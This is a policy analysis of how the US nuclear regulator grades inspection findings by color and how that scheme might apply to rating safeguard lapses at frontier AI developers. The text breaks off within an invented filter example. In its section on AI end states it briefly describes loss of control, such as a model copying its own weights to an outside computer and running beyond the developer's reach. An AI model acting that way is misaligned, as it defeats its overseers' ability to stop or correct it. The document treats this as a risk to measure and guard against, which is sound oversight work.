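# Rating the significance of AI oversight findings without a mature probabilistic risk model

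## How the US nuclear regulator turns an inspection finding into a color

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial nuclear power plants. Its inspectors regularly find failings by a plant's operator, such as a poorly maintained pump, a missed test or an emergency drill that went wrong. Most of these matter little to safety, but a few matter a great deal. Since 2000, the NRC has rated the significance of such findings by color, from green (least significant) through white and yellow to red (most significant). For many findings, it determines the color by calculating how much the failing raised the chance of an accident that damages the reactor core.

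People who inspect the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also need to tell serious failings from trivial ones, but they have no accepted model for calculating how serious a failing is. The nuclear scheme is still a good place to start, because its rules are public and 25 years of use have shown where calculation helps and how much still depends on judgment.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

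The colors are part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced on 1 April 2000. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the previous process had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. The new one was meant to ensure that different people who start from the same facts and assumptions arrive at the same grade.

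The NRC's *ROP Framework* describes two sources of information about a plant. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Inspectors, some of whom work permanently at each plant, check what the indicators miss. The indicators and inspections cover seven areas that the agency calls cornerstones. Three concern the reactor: preventing events that start accidents, keeping the systems that respond to those events ready, and maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material. The other four are emergency preparedness, worker radiation exposure, public radiation exposure, and security.

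### What a probabilistic risk assessment calculates

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists the ways an accident can happen and estimates how often each would occur. Analysts begin with an initiating event that disrupts normal operation, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the electricity grid. They then draw an event tree, in which each fork represents a safeguard that either works or fails. Each path through the tree is one possible sequence of events, ending with a safe reactor or a damaged core. To estimate the chance that a safeguard fails, they draw a fault tree, working backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

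Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a plant loses its grid connection once in twenty years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two emergency generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start. If the failures were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But one bad delivery of fuel could stop both generators, and a competent fault tree includes such common-cause failures. Suppose they add 0.0006, bringing the probability of losing both generators to 0.001. If the operators then have a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time, this path leads to core damage 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5×10⁻⁶ times a year, or once in 200,000 years. The plant's core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage.

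If one generator is out of service, the chance of having no generator rises from 0.001 to at least 0.02, and the path's frequency rises twentyfold, to 10⁻⁴ a year. This is so even though no storm has come and no one outside the plant would notice anything wrong. A PRA therefore gives an inspector a way to measure how serious a failing was even if it did no harm. The NRC has its own model of each plant for this purpose.

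The agency also tracks end states, or undesired outcomes, other than core damage. Large early release frequency counts only accidents that let a significant amount of radioactive material escape before people nearby have had time to leave, so that some could fall ill or die soon afterwards. The NRC's *Containment Integrity Significance Determination Process* (2020) defines "nearby" as within a mile of the site boundary. The measure leaves out cancers that appear years later. People had to choose to exclude those cancers, just as they had to choose core damage as an outcome to count.

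### The four colors

The NRC turns a finding into a color using a written procedure called the significance determination process (SDP). The current edition, the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), gives each color a verbal definition and a numerical range for the increase over the plant's normal risk. The ranges have not changed since the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2011), but two of the verbal definitions have.

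| Color | Added core damage frequency (per year) | Added large early release frequency (per year) | Significance label, 2011 | Significance label, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 10⁻⁶ | up to 10⁻⁷ | very low | very low |
| White | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ | low to moderate | low |
| Yellow | above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | substantial | moderate |
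| Red | above 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁵ | high | high |

Green means the operator's performance is acceptable and the plant fully meets the relevant cornerstone's objectives. White means performance is acceptable but outside the normal range of risk, with a minimal loss of safety margin. Yellow means performance has declined but is still acceptable, with a significant loss of safety margin. Red means performance has declined, possibly with an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

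According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), the agency took both measures from Regulatory Guide 1.174, its guidance on using PRA to judge proposed changes to a plant's license conditions. The tenfold gap between the two columns of numbers comes from the same guide. Because of that gap, the release column can produce the worse color only when more than a tenth of the added core damage accidents would also cause a large early release.

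The NRC chose one in a million as a threshold; no fact about reactors dictates it. The NRC (2020) says it based the thresholds for performance indicators on both risk and how it wanted to respond to different levels of performance, and the SDP follows the same scale. Each band between green and red is also a factor of ten wide. The agency defends this width because analysts' assumptions vary, and a wide band keeps modest disagreements from changing the color. Such disagreements can still change the color of a finding close to a boundary.

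The label for white has changed from "low to moderate" to "low", and the label for yellow from "substantial" to "moderate". The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2020) still used the old labels, so the change came in one of the two later revisions, in December 2024 or April 2026. The revision history describes both as largely editorial and does not list new labels for either. The agency's public web page still uses the old ones. The definition of red changed too. Under the 2011 definition, red performance "is" associated with an unacceptable loss of margin, but enough margin "still exists" to prevent undue risk to the public. The 2026 definition uses "may" in both statements, which softens the first but also makes the second less reassuring.

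This probably matters little for a reactor, because an added core damage frequency of 3×10⁻⁵ is yellow whatever adjective describes it. If the scale had consisted only of adjectives, nothing would have fixed the meaning of each color.

### What each color sets in motion

When a finding is green, the operator only has to correct the problem through its own corrective action program, and the NRC normally takes no formal enforcement action even if the failing broke a rule. If a finding above green involves a broken rule, the NRC issues a notice of violation, and the operator must reply with a plan. The NRC also enters the color into the Action Matrix, a table that combines findings with performance indicators and assigns each plant one of five levels of regulatory response.

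The matrix works by counting items of each color. One or two white items move a reactor out of the top category. Three whites in the same broad area of performance, or one degraded cornerstone, call for a heavier supplemental inspection, and several yellows or a single red call for the heaviest, according to the NRC's outline of its inspection procedures. At the upper levels, senior managers from headquarters and the regional offices become involved, and the agency can issue orders or suspend the plant's license. Fines play a small part, and the NRC generally reserves them for violations such as deliberately misreporting information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns.

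Few plants fall into the lower performance categories. For 2024, the NRC (2025) put 85 of 94 reactors in the highest category and the other nine in the second-highest.

### From a fault to a finding

Suppose an inspector discovers that a safety pump does not work. The NRC rates the deficient performance that led to the fault, such as the operator's failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure, rather than the broken pump itself. It calls this distinction a "subtle yet extremely important and fundamental tenet" of the process. The pump is a degraded condition, and the agency uses its effect on core damage frequency to measure the effect of the poor procedure. To connect the two, inspectors need a reasonable judgment that the poor performance contributed significantly to the fault, not a full root-cause investigation, which could take months.

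If a fault did not result from deficient performance, the NRC gives it no color, however dangerous it was. Pumps sometimes fail at well-run plants, and the NRC counts such failures as part of the baseline risk, which is the risk of a large industrial facility with everyone doing their job. If that risk looks too high, the remedy is a better rule, and the agency has other procedures for that. A color therefore measures the danger that deficient performance added, rather than how dangerous the plant was on a given day.

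This matters when equipment outages or findings overlap. The NRC gives the example of three pieces of equipment being out of service at once, one because of deficient performance, one because of a random failure and one for planned testing. The combined risk could be very significant, but the SDP rates only the first outage and assumes the usual average availability for the other two pieces of equipment. The SDP also rates two independent findings separately when they overlap in time, each as if the other problem did not exist. The NRC then combines the ratings in the Action Matrix.

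Rating unrelated lapses separately is defensible as a way of judging performance, but it can badly understate risk. In the generator example, losing one generator raises the frequency of core damage by this path from 5×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ a year. Losing both raises it to 5×10⁻³, a further fiftyfold increase. If a single bad procedure disabled both generators, the NRC would rate the combined effect, but if two unrelated lapses did, it would rate each lapse on the first increase only. How an inspector divides problems into findings can therefore matter as much as the risk model.

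### Minor or green: the 2026 revision

A deficiency can get a color only if it is more than minor. The operator must still correct a minor deficiency, but it does not become a finding. Inspectors had long disagreed about where to draw this line, and in 2026 the agency moved it as part of a broader revision of the oversight process. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the revision the most substantial since the process began.

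The revision reduced the amount of inspection and changed how deficiencies are screened. Staff proposed cutting inspection at a typical site from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, a reduction of 38%, with security inspections taking one of the largest cuts. Under the new screening test, a deficiency counts as more than minor only if it had some "actual impact". This does not require harm, so a fault that would have stopped a safety pump from running counts even if the pump was never needed. A loss of safety margin that left the pump able to run does not count, nor does a problem that might have made the plant less reliable in future.

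The commissioners approved both parts, with changes to some of the inspections, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 25 March. The agency expects to document fewer green findings as a result, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The criteria for white, yellow and red did not change.

NRC staff based the case for fewer inspections partly on the ratings themselves. The average number of findings above green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. Staff attributed much of the drop to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less risky, but some of it came from a re-evaluation of the thresholds for security findings. The agency was also under pressure from a 2024 statute and a 2025 executive order to reduce the burden on operators. Staff listed the possible risks: inspectors might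 miss hidden problems or notice early signs of decline later, and outsiders might lose confidence in a program that reports fewer findings. At least one person formally dissented over the new screening test, though the agency has not published the text of the dissent. A review of the whole revision is due in December 2028.

### From a finding to a final color

The NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020) describes the three phases traditionally used to assess a finding at an operating reactor. In the first, an inspector uses a set of questions to quickly screen out findings that are almost certainly green. The second, where the agency uses it, is a simplified and deliberately cautious estimate. The third is a detailed risk evaluation, which the NRC leaves to trained analysts. An experienced inspector needs 18 to 24 months to learn to run the risk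 models, and the agency worries that anyone without the training will use them as a black box.

When a finding does not screen to green, a review board of managers can meet early to agree on what the deficiency was. The Significance and Enforcement Review Panel then chooses a preliminary color. If that color is above green, the operator may respond in writing or at a public conference before the panel decides the final color, and may appeal afterwards. The agency considers the operator's response but does not negotiate with it. Agency staff must justify any color above green, but they do not have to prove every assumption behind it. The agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

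### A worked example: the failed pump

Take an invented plant with a baseline core damage frequency of 2×10⁻⁵ a year. Poor maintenance disables a pump, and with the pump marked as failed the model gives 8×10⁻⁵ a year. The plant did not run in that state all year, so the analyst takes a weighted average:

new annual frequency = (degraded frequency × fraction of the year degraded) + (baseline frequency × remaining fraction of the year)

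(The formula as printed in the 2021 technical basis multiplies both terms by the degraded fraction. That looks like a misprint, since the accompanying text describes a weighted average.)

If the pump was out for 90 days, the new annual frequency is 8×10⁻⁵ × 90/365 + 2×10⁻⁵ × 275/365, or about 3.5×10⁻⁵. Subtracting the baseline leaves an increase of 1.5×10⁻⁵, which is yellow. Multiplying the difference between the two frequencies, 6×10⁻⁵, by the fraction of the year the pump was out gives the same answer. For a 30-day outage, the increase is 4.9×10⁻⁶, which is white.

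The pump and the bad maintenance are the same in both cases. The only difference is the exposure time, which is how long the safeguard was degraded. The finding would be green for an outage of up to about six days and yellow for one longer than about 61 days, but it could not reach red even if the pump were out for the whole year. If three in ten of the added core damage accidents would also cause a large early release, the 30-day outage would add 1.5×10⁻⁶ to the large early release frequency, and the release measure would make the finding yellow instead of white.

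Exposure time is often uncertain because an idle pump can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. Under the NRC's 2020 edition, if the time of failure was unknown, analysts counted half the time since the pump last demonstrably worked, plus any repair time. A pump that passed a test 60 days before an inspector found it broken would have an exposure time of 30 days plus the repair time. The 2026 edition drops this rule from its definition of exposure time and refers analysts to a separate handbook.

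The calculation is different when bad work triggers an upset, such as an emergency shutdown. Analysts then set the frequency of that initiating event to 1, because it happened, and set all the others to zero. They mark as failed any equipment that failed during the event and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. They then subtract the baseline probability and compare the result with the thresholds, so a near miss can get a bad color even though the core was not damaged.

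The NRC does not base a finding's color on the calculated risk alone. It calls the process "risk-informed" and reserves the term "risk-based" for decisions that rest solely on the results of a risk assessment. In 2011 the NRC said that uncertainties in the models and gaps in the data made it impracticable to rely on the results that heavily. The technical basis still treats the models as approximations, useful mainly for showing people which assumptions matter so that others can challenge them. The core damage models do not cover some findings, in areas such as emergency planning, and the agency rates those by other criteria.

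### Who inspects frontier AI developers

Frontier AI's closest equivalent to resident inspectors is a few outside evaluators whom the companies invite to test their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models, has worked with OpenAI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also runs its own tests on leading models. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

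None of these evaluators or public bodies appears to grade its findings on a published significance scale. If METR's staff found that one of Anthropic's safeguards had been off for a month, they could report this and argue that it was serious, but they would have no agreed threshold to compare it with and no matrix setting out a required response.

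## How the regulator rates findings that its risk models do not cover

The NRC has no usable risk model for many of its findings, but it still rates them by color. A core damage model cannot measure the significance of neglected emergency sirens or radioactive waste shipped in the wrong container. For most failings of this kind, the NRC has written rules that assign a color based on the facts of the case. When neither a model nor a rule fits, its staff make a structured judgment using Appendix M.

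### When staff may use Appendix M

Most of the SDP's appendices each deal with one kind of finding, and Appendix M is the fallback. Its current text, the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, dates from October 2024 and applies to all seven cornerstones.

Staff can use Appendix M if another appendix directs them to it, as NRC guidance on security findings does when the usual security method is not sufficient. Otherwise, they must conclude that no other appendix suits the finding, perhaps because the available information would not support a reliable evaluation in reasonable time. The Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, which also chooses preliminary colors, must then confirm that conclusion.

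Staff may not use Appendix M just because another method's result looks too high or too low. They have to use the proper method and, if they think the result calls for the wrong response, seek a deviation from the Action Matrix. This separates judging how serious a failing was from deciding what to do about it. Without the ban, anyone unhappy with a calculated yellow rating could switch to a looser method and argue for white, so the numerical thresholds would constrain ratings only when everyone already agreed with them.

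### Ruling colors out

Staff begin with a quick, cautious evaluation to rule out colors. They might assume, for example, that operators would do little or nothing to recover from the failure. If this gives an added core damage frequency of at most 6×10⁻⁵ a year, the finding cannot be red, which starts at 10⁻⁴. It could still be green, white or yellow, because the true figure could be much lower. If even the cautious evaluation gives green, the finding is green and the assessment ends.

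The evaluation can be qualitative. When staff cannot quantify the result, they can look at how an existing appendix treats a comparable failing. If the result might be above green, they record the most influential assumptions, any information gaps and, where practical, how different assumptions would change the result.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* gives two warnings about this step. In a complex system, it can be hard to tell which assumptions are cautious, so an estimate that looks like the worst case may not be. Also, if staff use the estimate as a starting point for the discussion that follows, they should allow for the bias they deliberately built into it.

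### The seven attributes

Staff then assess the finding on seven attributes.

| Attribute | What staff consider |
|---|---|
| Defense in depth | How the failing affected the layers of protection |
| Safety margin | Whether equipment still had enough spare capacity to cope with conditions worse than expected |
| Extent of condition | Whether the problem was isolated or could affect several pieces of equipment |
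| Degree of degradation | How badly the failing weakened the equipment or program |
| Exposure time | How long the problem went uncorrected |
| Recovery actions | Whether established procedures could have restored the function or limited the harm |
| Additional attributes | Anything else with a clear link to safety |

Defense in depth gets by far the most guidance. Staff consider whether the remaining layers are reasonably balanced, whether backups are independent and work on different principles, and whether one cause could defeat several of them. They also look at the physical barriers around the fuel, protection against human error, and the plant's design criteria. They ask whether the plant has come to rely too heavily on procedures and inspections to make up for weakened equipment. The NRC prefers engineered systems to measures that depend on people carrying out a program properly.

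The last row of the table could cover almost any argument, so the NRC limits its use. Before adding an attribute, staff should consider whether other decision makers would reasonably be expected to raise the same one. They must also exclude matters relevant only to licensing and any failures beyond the specific degraded condition. The second exclusion matches the NRC's practice of rating unrelated lapses separately.

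Inspectors, risk analysts and engineers weigh the attributes together and decide on a color without using a formula. If the color is above green, they fill in a form with one row for each attribute, a space for the evidence and reasoning, and a line at the bottom for the color. The form then goes to the review panel. For a green finding, the inspection report records the methods and results.

### Floods, portable pumps and a mispackaged shipment

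The NRC issued Appendix M in December 2006. A review of the SDP four years earlier had shown the need for another way to rate findings that were hard to quantify. A formal staff dissent and an inspector general's audit had partly prompted that review. Use of Appendix M later rose for a time, partly because of findings about external flooding, and then fell.

Staff also used it for findings about FLEX equipment, the portable pumps and generators that plants keep for extreme events. An appendix for this equipment already existed, but it was not appropriate because analysts knew too little about how reliable the equipment was and how well people would perform outside the control room. The NRC says later work has largely filled this gap.

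In another case, a plant shipped radioactive material in the wrong packaging. The appendix on public radiation safety covered transport, but its drafters had not thought of this mistake, so staff rated the finding under Appendix M while the agency wrote a new rule. The technical basis does not record the plant, the finding's color, or which attributes decided the outcome.

The NRC's *Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* now has a rule for incorrect packaging, which applies even if the shipment arrived without incident. The finding is generally green if the material did not need a Type B package, the kind required for larger quantities of radioactivity, and white if it did. It is yellow if the radioactivity exceeds five times the limit for the weaker Type A package, and red if it exceeds ten times. Rating these findings once required a panel's judgment but now mostly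 requires measuring the radioactivity. The NRC expects staff to consider developing such a tool whenever a type of finding becomes frequent enough.

### The missing weights

Appendix M gives its attributes no weights or cut-offs, so two panels could agree on every row of the form and still choose different colors. Staff know that a longer exposure time is worse, but the NRC does not tell them what counts as long, or whether a good recovery plan can make up for a badly degraded safeguard.

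The NRC's *Technical Basis for Non-Quantitative Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making* (2016), a draft revision, reports feedback from inside and outside the agency that Appendix M may have led to "less than optimal" decisions. The commissioners had also asked staff to consider whether clearer guidance on qualitative factors would make the process more transparent and predictable.

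The draft proposed a scoring system in which staff would grade the failing's influence on each attribute as low, medium or high, weighting all attributes equally. One or two low grades would leave the preliminary color unchanged. Two medium grades could raise it, and a single high grade should raise it, though never above the worst color that the cautious first evaluation allowed.

Some of the rules would have produced strange results, even though they look objective. A low grade meant that the failing had no consequential effect, but the grade rose to high if the failing involved more than three of an attribute's listed criteria. Defense in depth had seven criteria, so a failing that involved four of them without consequence could have received a worse color. Exposure time counted only if it was longer than about six months, yet for the pump in the earlier worked example, 61 days was enough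 to reach the boundary between white and yellow.

The NRC dropped the plan for a more quantitative overhaul, citing feedback, declining use of Appendix M, and improvements elsewhere in the process. This was probably the right decision given the flaws in the draft, but it did not address the original objection.

The agency accepts judgment for three main reasons. First, a calculation can be less reliable than it looks. If a year-long failing meant that a flood would certainly damage the core, but analysts could only estimate the flood's frequency as between once in 5,000 years and once in two million years, the added core damage frequency would be anywhere from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁷ a year, and the finding could be any color from red to green. Second, no analysis can measure the risks missing from a model, while defense in depth offers some protection even against failures nobody foresaw. Third,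 a delay in assigning the color also delays the follow-up inspection and the correction of the problem.

These reasons are good grounds for distrusting some calculations. They are not evidence that panels judge well, or that two panels would agree.

### Radiation doses

Radiation findings are easier to rate because inspectors can often use a dose. For routine releases of radioactive material, the finding is green if the dose to a member of the public stayed within the plant's design objectives and the applicable federal standard. Above that, it is white up to 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose), yellow up to 0.5 rem and red beyond. The annual legal limit for a member of the public is 0.1 rem. For radioactive material that escapes the operator's control, white starts at 0.005 rem, and the boundaries for yellow and red are the same.

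A finding can also be white even if nobody has shown that the dose was too high, provided the operator has substantially failed to run its program for controlling releases. An example is having no data from which to assess the public's dose. An improperly calibrated instrument is usually not enough, because other plant records normally make it possible to reconstruct the release and put an upper limit on the dose.

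Findings about environmental monitoring are always green. The NRC reasons that this monitoring checks whether the plant's controls work but does not control anything. If the monitoring detects unexpected radioactivity, staff rate the deficiencies that caused it under the rules for releases.

### Emergency planning

The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) does not use core damage figures. An emergency plan is meant for when the other protections have failed, so the NRC disregards the probability of an accident when rating the significance of a flaw in the plan. In effect, staff assume that the emergency has happened and consider what effect the flaw would have had.

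Regulations set 16 planning standards for emergency plans. A group of specialists from the NRC and industry, with input from the public, identified the most important ones when they developed the process. Six now count as risk-significant:

- classifying the emergency
- notifying the authorities
- assessing the release of radioactivity
- recommending protective measures
- having enough emergency staff
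- having working emergency facilities

The color of a flaw in preparedness depends mainly on whether the flaw affected one of these six and whether the function was lost or only degraded. A function is lost if the operator could not have carried it out in an emergency. It is degraded if there is still reasonable assurance that the operator would have carried it out, perhaps by using another system. The circumstances at the time of discovery do not affect the rating. For example, a faulty criterion for declaring an emergency during operation is rated the same even if the plant was shut down when the inspector found it.

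A failure during a real emergency generally gets a worse color than a flaw found in a routine inspection. Its significance depends mainly on the severity of the emergency, measured by the level the operator should have declared, and on whether the failure involved one of the six standards.

Drills need different treatment because their purpose is to expose mistakes. If the operator notices and corrects a weakness in its staff's performance, the NRC normally does not count the weakness as a finding. The agency reasons that penalizing operators for identifying weaknesses could lead them to stop doing so. But if the operator overlooks a failure in a key task during a full-scale exercise, it may receive a white finding for missing the failure.

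Because these ratings assume that the emergency has occurred, their colors don't measure risk on the same scale as other findings. A white finding for a drill error that the operator overlooked and a white finding for an added core damage frequency of 5×10⁻⁶ both count as white in the Action Matrix, although the NRC has not calculated whether they add similar amounts of risk.

### Cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is the most similar of these areas to the misuse of AI, because in both the danger comes from people who look for weaknesses. The NRC restricted access to its method for rating cybersecurity findings until May 2026, when it released *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026).

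Unless a real attack has already done damage, inspectors go through four screening steps:

1. Could an attacker reach an important digital device, for example through a network connection or a USB stick?
2. Does the device have a weakness that the attacker could exploit?
3. Could the operator detect the attack and respond in time?
4. Could the operator prevent harm to the plant's functions?

None of the steps requires an estimate of how often anyone would attack the plant. If any of the four protections holds, the finding is green. If all four fail, inspectors move to a flowchart for the kind of function at risk. For safety functions, the flowchart works roughly as follows.

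| What the attack would affect | Low (white) | Moderate (yellow) | High (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | Loss of grid power or emergency power | Station blackout | Blackout, and the plant cannot shut down safely |
| The system that shuts the reactor down automatically | Impaired but still working | Unable to work | Unable to work during an upset that requires it |
| Other systems important to risk | One lost | Two lost | Three or more lost |

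Inspectors must count each lost system, even if a different system could do the same job. They must also count any system that fails because another one did. In the NRC's example, an attack on one controller disables the emergency generators, and two other systems fail without power. Three systems are lost, so the significance is high.

If the flowchart misrepresents a finding, staff can do a more detailed assessment, which may include a core damage calculation, and must explain why its result differs from the flowchart's. They cannot do this for findings about an attack that shut the reactor down. Like Appendix M, this rule lets staff depart from the standard method, but here they replace a coarse method with a finer one. The document's instructions still use the old labels for white and yellow, while its flowchart uses the new ones.

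A few weeks after the release, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) showed how much a rating depends on the step before the flowchart. The auditors called the program fundamentally robust and able to adapt to new threats, but they found its guidance unclear. The guidance lists the controls plants should have but gives little detail on how fully to implement them or how to judge whether they are good enough. Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors identified 339 deficiencies involving 73 security controls.

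Some operators told the auditors that inspectors applied their own interpretations. The auditors also watched one inspection in which plant staff and inspectors repeatedly disagreed about how to evaluate particular controls. This evidence is limited, and the operators have an interest in the matter, but inspectors themselves asked for more examples of past decisions. The NRC had not updated its collection of examples since November 2023 and planned to abolish it.

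After each inspection, NRC staff from headquarters and the regions discuss the findings at the Cyber Security Issues Forum. The inspecting region may then change a finding's severity or withdraw it. The forum is meant to make decisions consistent, but the inspection procedure does not explain how the forum can affect a finding, so a plant may not understand why its finding changed. The auditors recommended clearer guidance on the controls and a written explanation of the forum's role. A flowchart can give the same color for the same answers, but it does little for consistency if inspectors disagree about whether a control was adequate.

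### Reactors under construction

In February 2026, the NRC issued rules for overseeing the construction of advanced reactors, which include small modular designs and large reactors with enhanced safety features. A reactor that has never run has no core to damage, so staff consider what would happen if nobody corrected the fault. The NRC's *Dispositioning Advanced Power Reactor Construction Noncompliances* (2026) bases a finding's color on three fundamental safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and containing radioactive material. A finding is green if equipment would fail but the plant could still perform all three functions, white if the fault would prevent the plant from performing one of them, and yellow if it would prevent more than one.

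The scale ends there: the NRC's *Advanced Reactor Construction Oversight Program Basis Document* (2026) defines green, white and yellow, but no red.

A finding is also green if the builder has a later quality check that would catch the fault. The check must be properly defined, already scheduled to take place before the plant may operate, and able to detect the problem with reasonable certainty.

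If these criteria do not determine the color, staff use a short version of Appendix M. They may consider a PRA if one exists, but the NRC tells them not to request one from the company.

Some violations do not fit the color scale, including those that caused actual harm, were willful or obstructed the NRC's oversight, for example by withholding a required report. The agency handles these through traditional enforcement, which uses four severity levels, from IV (least serious) to I. If the violation also involved a technical fault, the fault's significance helps determine the level. The NRC's *Assessment of Advanced Reactor Construction Projects* (2026) makes another exception for unlicensed vendors that assemble large parts of a reactor in a factory. Findings about these vendors generally get a notice without a color, although staff still use the color criteria to decide how closely to follow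 up.

### What AI inspectors could borrow

Several of these practices are not specific to nuclear regulation. AI inspectors could exclude the ratings that the evidence rules out, write down a reason under each attribute, and forbid switching methods just because someone dislikes the result. They could rate deception of inspectors on a separate scale, since its seriousness does not depend on how much technical risk it added. They could also treat a total lack of records as a serious finding in itself, because if a developer kept no logs while a safeguard was off, nobody can show that the lapse was harmless.

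For AI, one of the hardest numbers to estimate is how often someone will attempt a catastrophic misuse. Drawing on the emergency and cybersecurity methods, inspectors could avoid this estimate by assuming an attempt and examining what would have stopped it. The resulting ratings would show how weak the protection was, but they would not distinguish a common threat from a very rare one.

Other parts of the NRC's approach depend on a reactor's fixed design criteria. Staff can say that a pump has lost its function because the plant's license documents specify what it must do. They can judge a safety margin because engineering codes and the plant's safety analysis define an acceptable one. The three fundamental safety functions apply to every reactor design, and the dose thresholds are based on a measurable quantity. AI developers, by contrast, largely write their own safeguard standards and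 can revise them, and there is no agreed list of functions that every AI system's safeguards must perform. Someone therefore has to specify how well an AI safeguard should work before inspectors can call it degraded.

The cautious first evaluation would also rule out fewer ratings for AI. At a reactor, even a rough estimate can draw on decades of equipment data and a model of the plant. If inspectors make cautious assumptions about an AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon, they may be unable to rule out the worst rating for almost any lapse. The rating would then depend entirely on the attributes, and Appendix M does not say how to weight them.

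## Defining the quantity an AI rating should estimate

A rater has to say what a rating measures before choosing a method. When the NRC calculates that a finding is yellow, it has estimated how much the failing added to that year's chance of core damage. An AI inspector who calls a finding "serious" without naming a quantity might mean that harm was likely, or that it was unlikely but would have been enormous. A colleague who disagrees may be rating something else.

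### The formula

The NRC's calculation carries over to AI as follows:

incremental risk = (rate with the safeguard degraded − baseline rate) × exposure time

Both rates are the expected number of times a year that the chosen end state, or undesired outcome, occurs. The baseline rate assumes that every safeguard works. The degraded rate assumes the same model and users, and differs only in the safeguard that failed. Exposure time is the time from when the safeguard stopped working until it worked again, as a fraction of a year. It should include repair time, as it does for the NRC. If engineers discover a broken filter on Monday but users can still get around it until Friday, those days count toward exposure time. Raters can estimate the rates with a scenario-based risk model or a panel of experts.

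A rate multiplied by a time gives an expected number of events, which is approximately equal to a probability when the number is small. In 2006, the NRC explained that it divides this probability by one year to turn it back into an annual frequency. This assumes that the cause of the lapse, if left uncorrected, would keep producing similar lapses equally often. In effect, a single 40-day lapse is treated as if one occurred every year. The assumption is weaker for AI developers, who may replace the model and much of the software around it within a year.

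### Why core damage works as an end state

Core damage has three useful features. First, it comes before public harm. The NRC defines it as enough damage that radioactive material could escape from the core and affect public health. This can happen without the fuel melting or anything leaving the building, so analysts can estimate its likelihood without modeling the wind or the evacuation. Second, it is well defined. Engineers often use a numerical test, such as whether the metal tubes around the fuel reach 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Third, it can happen at every plant now operating in the United States, in roughly the same way.

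Core damage frequency stands in for effects on health, and *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) traces how the NRC linked the two. In 1986, the agency set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living nearby, and a similar goal for cancer deaths. Since nobody can easily measure such small effects, staff derived substitutes, including a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year. They assumed a large reactor of 2,441 megawatts (thermal) and a release that bypasses the containment building. A 5-megawatt microreactor would contain several orders of magnitude less radioactive material, so the same core damage frequency would mean far less danger. Since the measure does not transfer even between reactors of different sizes, it is unlikely to transfer to AI.

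### Candidates for AI

Three events could serve as the AI equivalent of core damage. One is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with enough computing power could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

| Candidate end state | Does it come before public harm? | Is it well defined? | Do all developers share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains the dangerous help sought | Yes, the user still has to act on it | Only with a written test of what counts | All whose models could give such help |
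| Someone steals the model's weights | Yes | Yes, for a complete copy | All except those that publish their weights |
| The developer can no longer stop a model | Usually, but harm may already be under way | Not yet | In principle |

The first candidate needs an equivalent of the 2,200-degree test. Specialists could list in advance the steps at which amateur weapon makers usually fail. The end state would count as reached when a user gets working instructions for one of those steps. The list would have to be confidential, which would make ratings harder for outsiders to check.

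The third, loss of control, is the hardest to define. It could mean that staff cannot halt one copy of a model for ten minutes, or that a copy is running indefinitely on computers the developer does not control. A rater would have to specify how long the loss of control must last and which means of stopping the model must have failed. Loss of control also overlaps with theft, because a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer could count as both.

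No single end state covers every finding. A weak password on the server that stores the weights makes theft more likely, but it doesn't help someone who asks the model about pathogens. If the end state is a dangerous answer, the password's incremental risk is zero. Likewise, a failed containment building may leave core damage frequency unchanged, so the NRC relies on its second measure, the frequency of large early releases, with thresholds ten times lower. AI raters would need a similar ratio between end states, and someone would have to decide how many dangerous answers are as bad as one theft.

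They could avoid this by estimating harm directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often a sequence of events begins by the probability that it runs to completion and by the harm that results. It measures the harm from cyberattacks in dollars. A common unit makes theft and misuse comparable, but the estimate then has to cover everything that happens after the end state, including whether a would-be attacker succeeds in the laboratory. That may be worth the effort when deciding whether to release a model. An earlier end state seems more practical for an inspector who has one failing to rate and a deadline.

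### An invented example: the missing filter

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A developer offers a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. A filter blocks such help, but a faulty update turns it off for 40 days on one connection, which business customers use to build their own products. The end state is that a malicious user obtains that help through this connection.

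One serious attempt a year is made on the route. It has to get past four layers of protection:

- the filter
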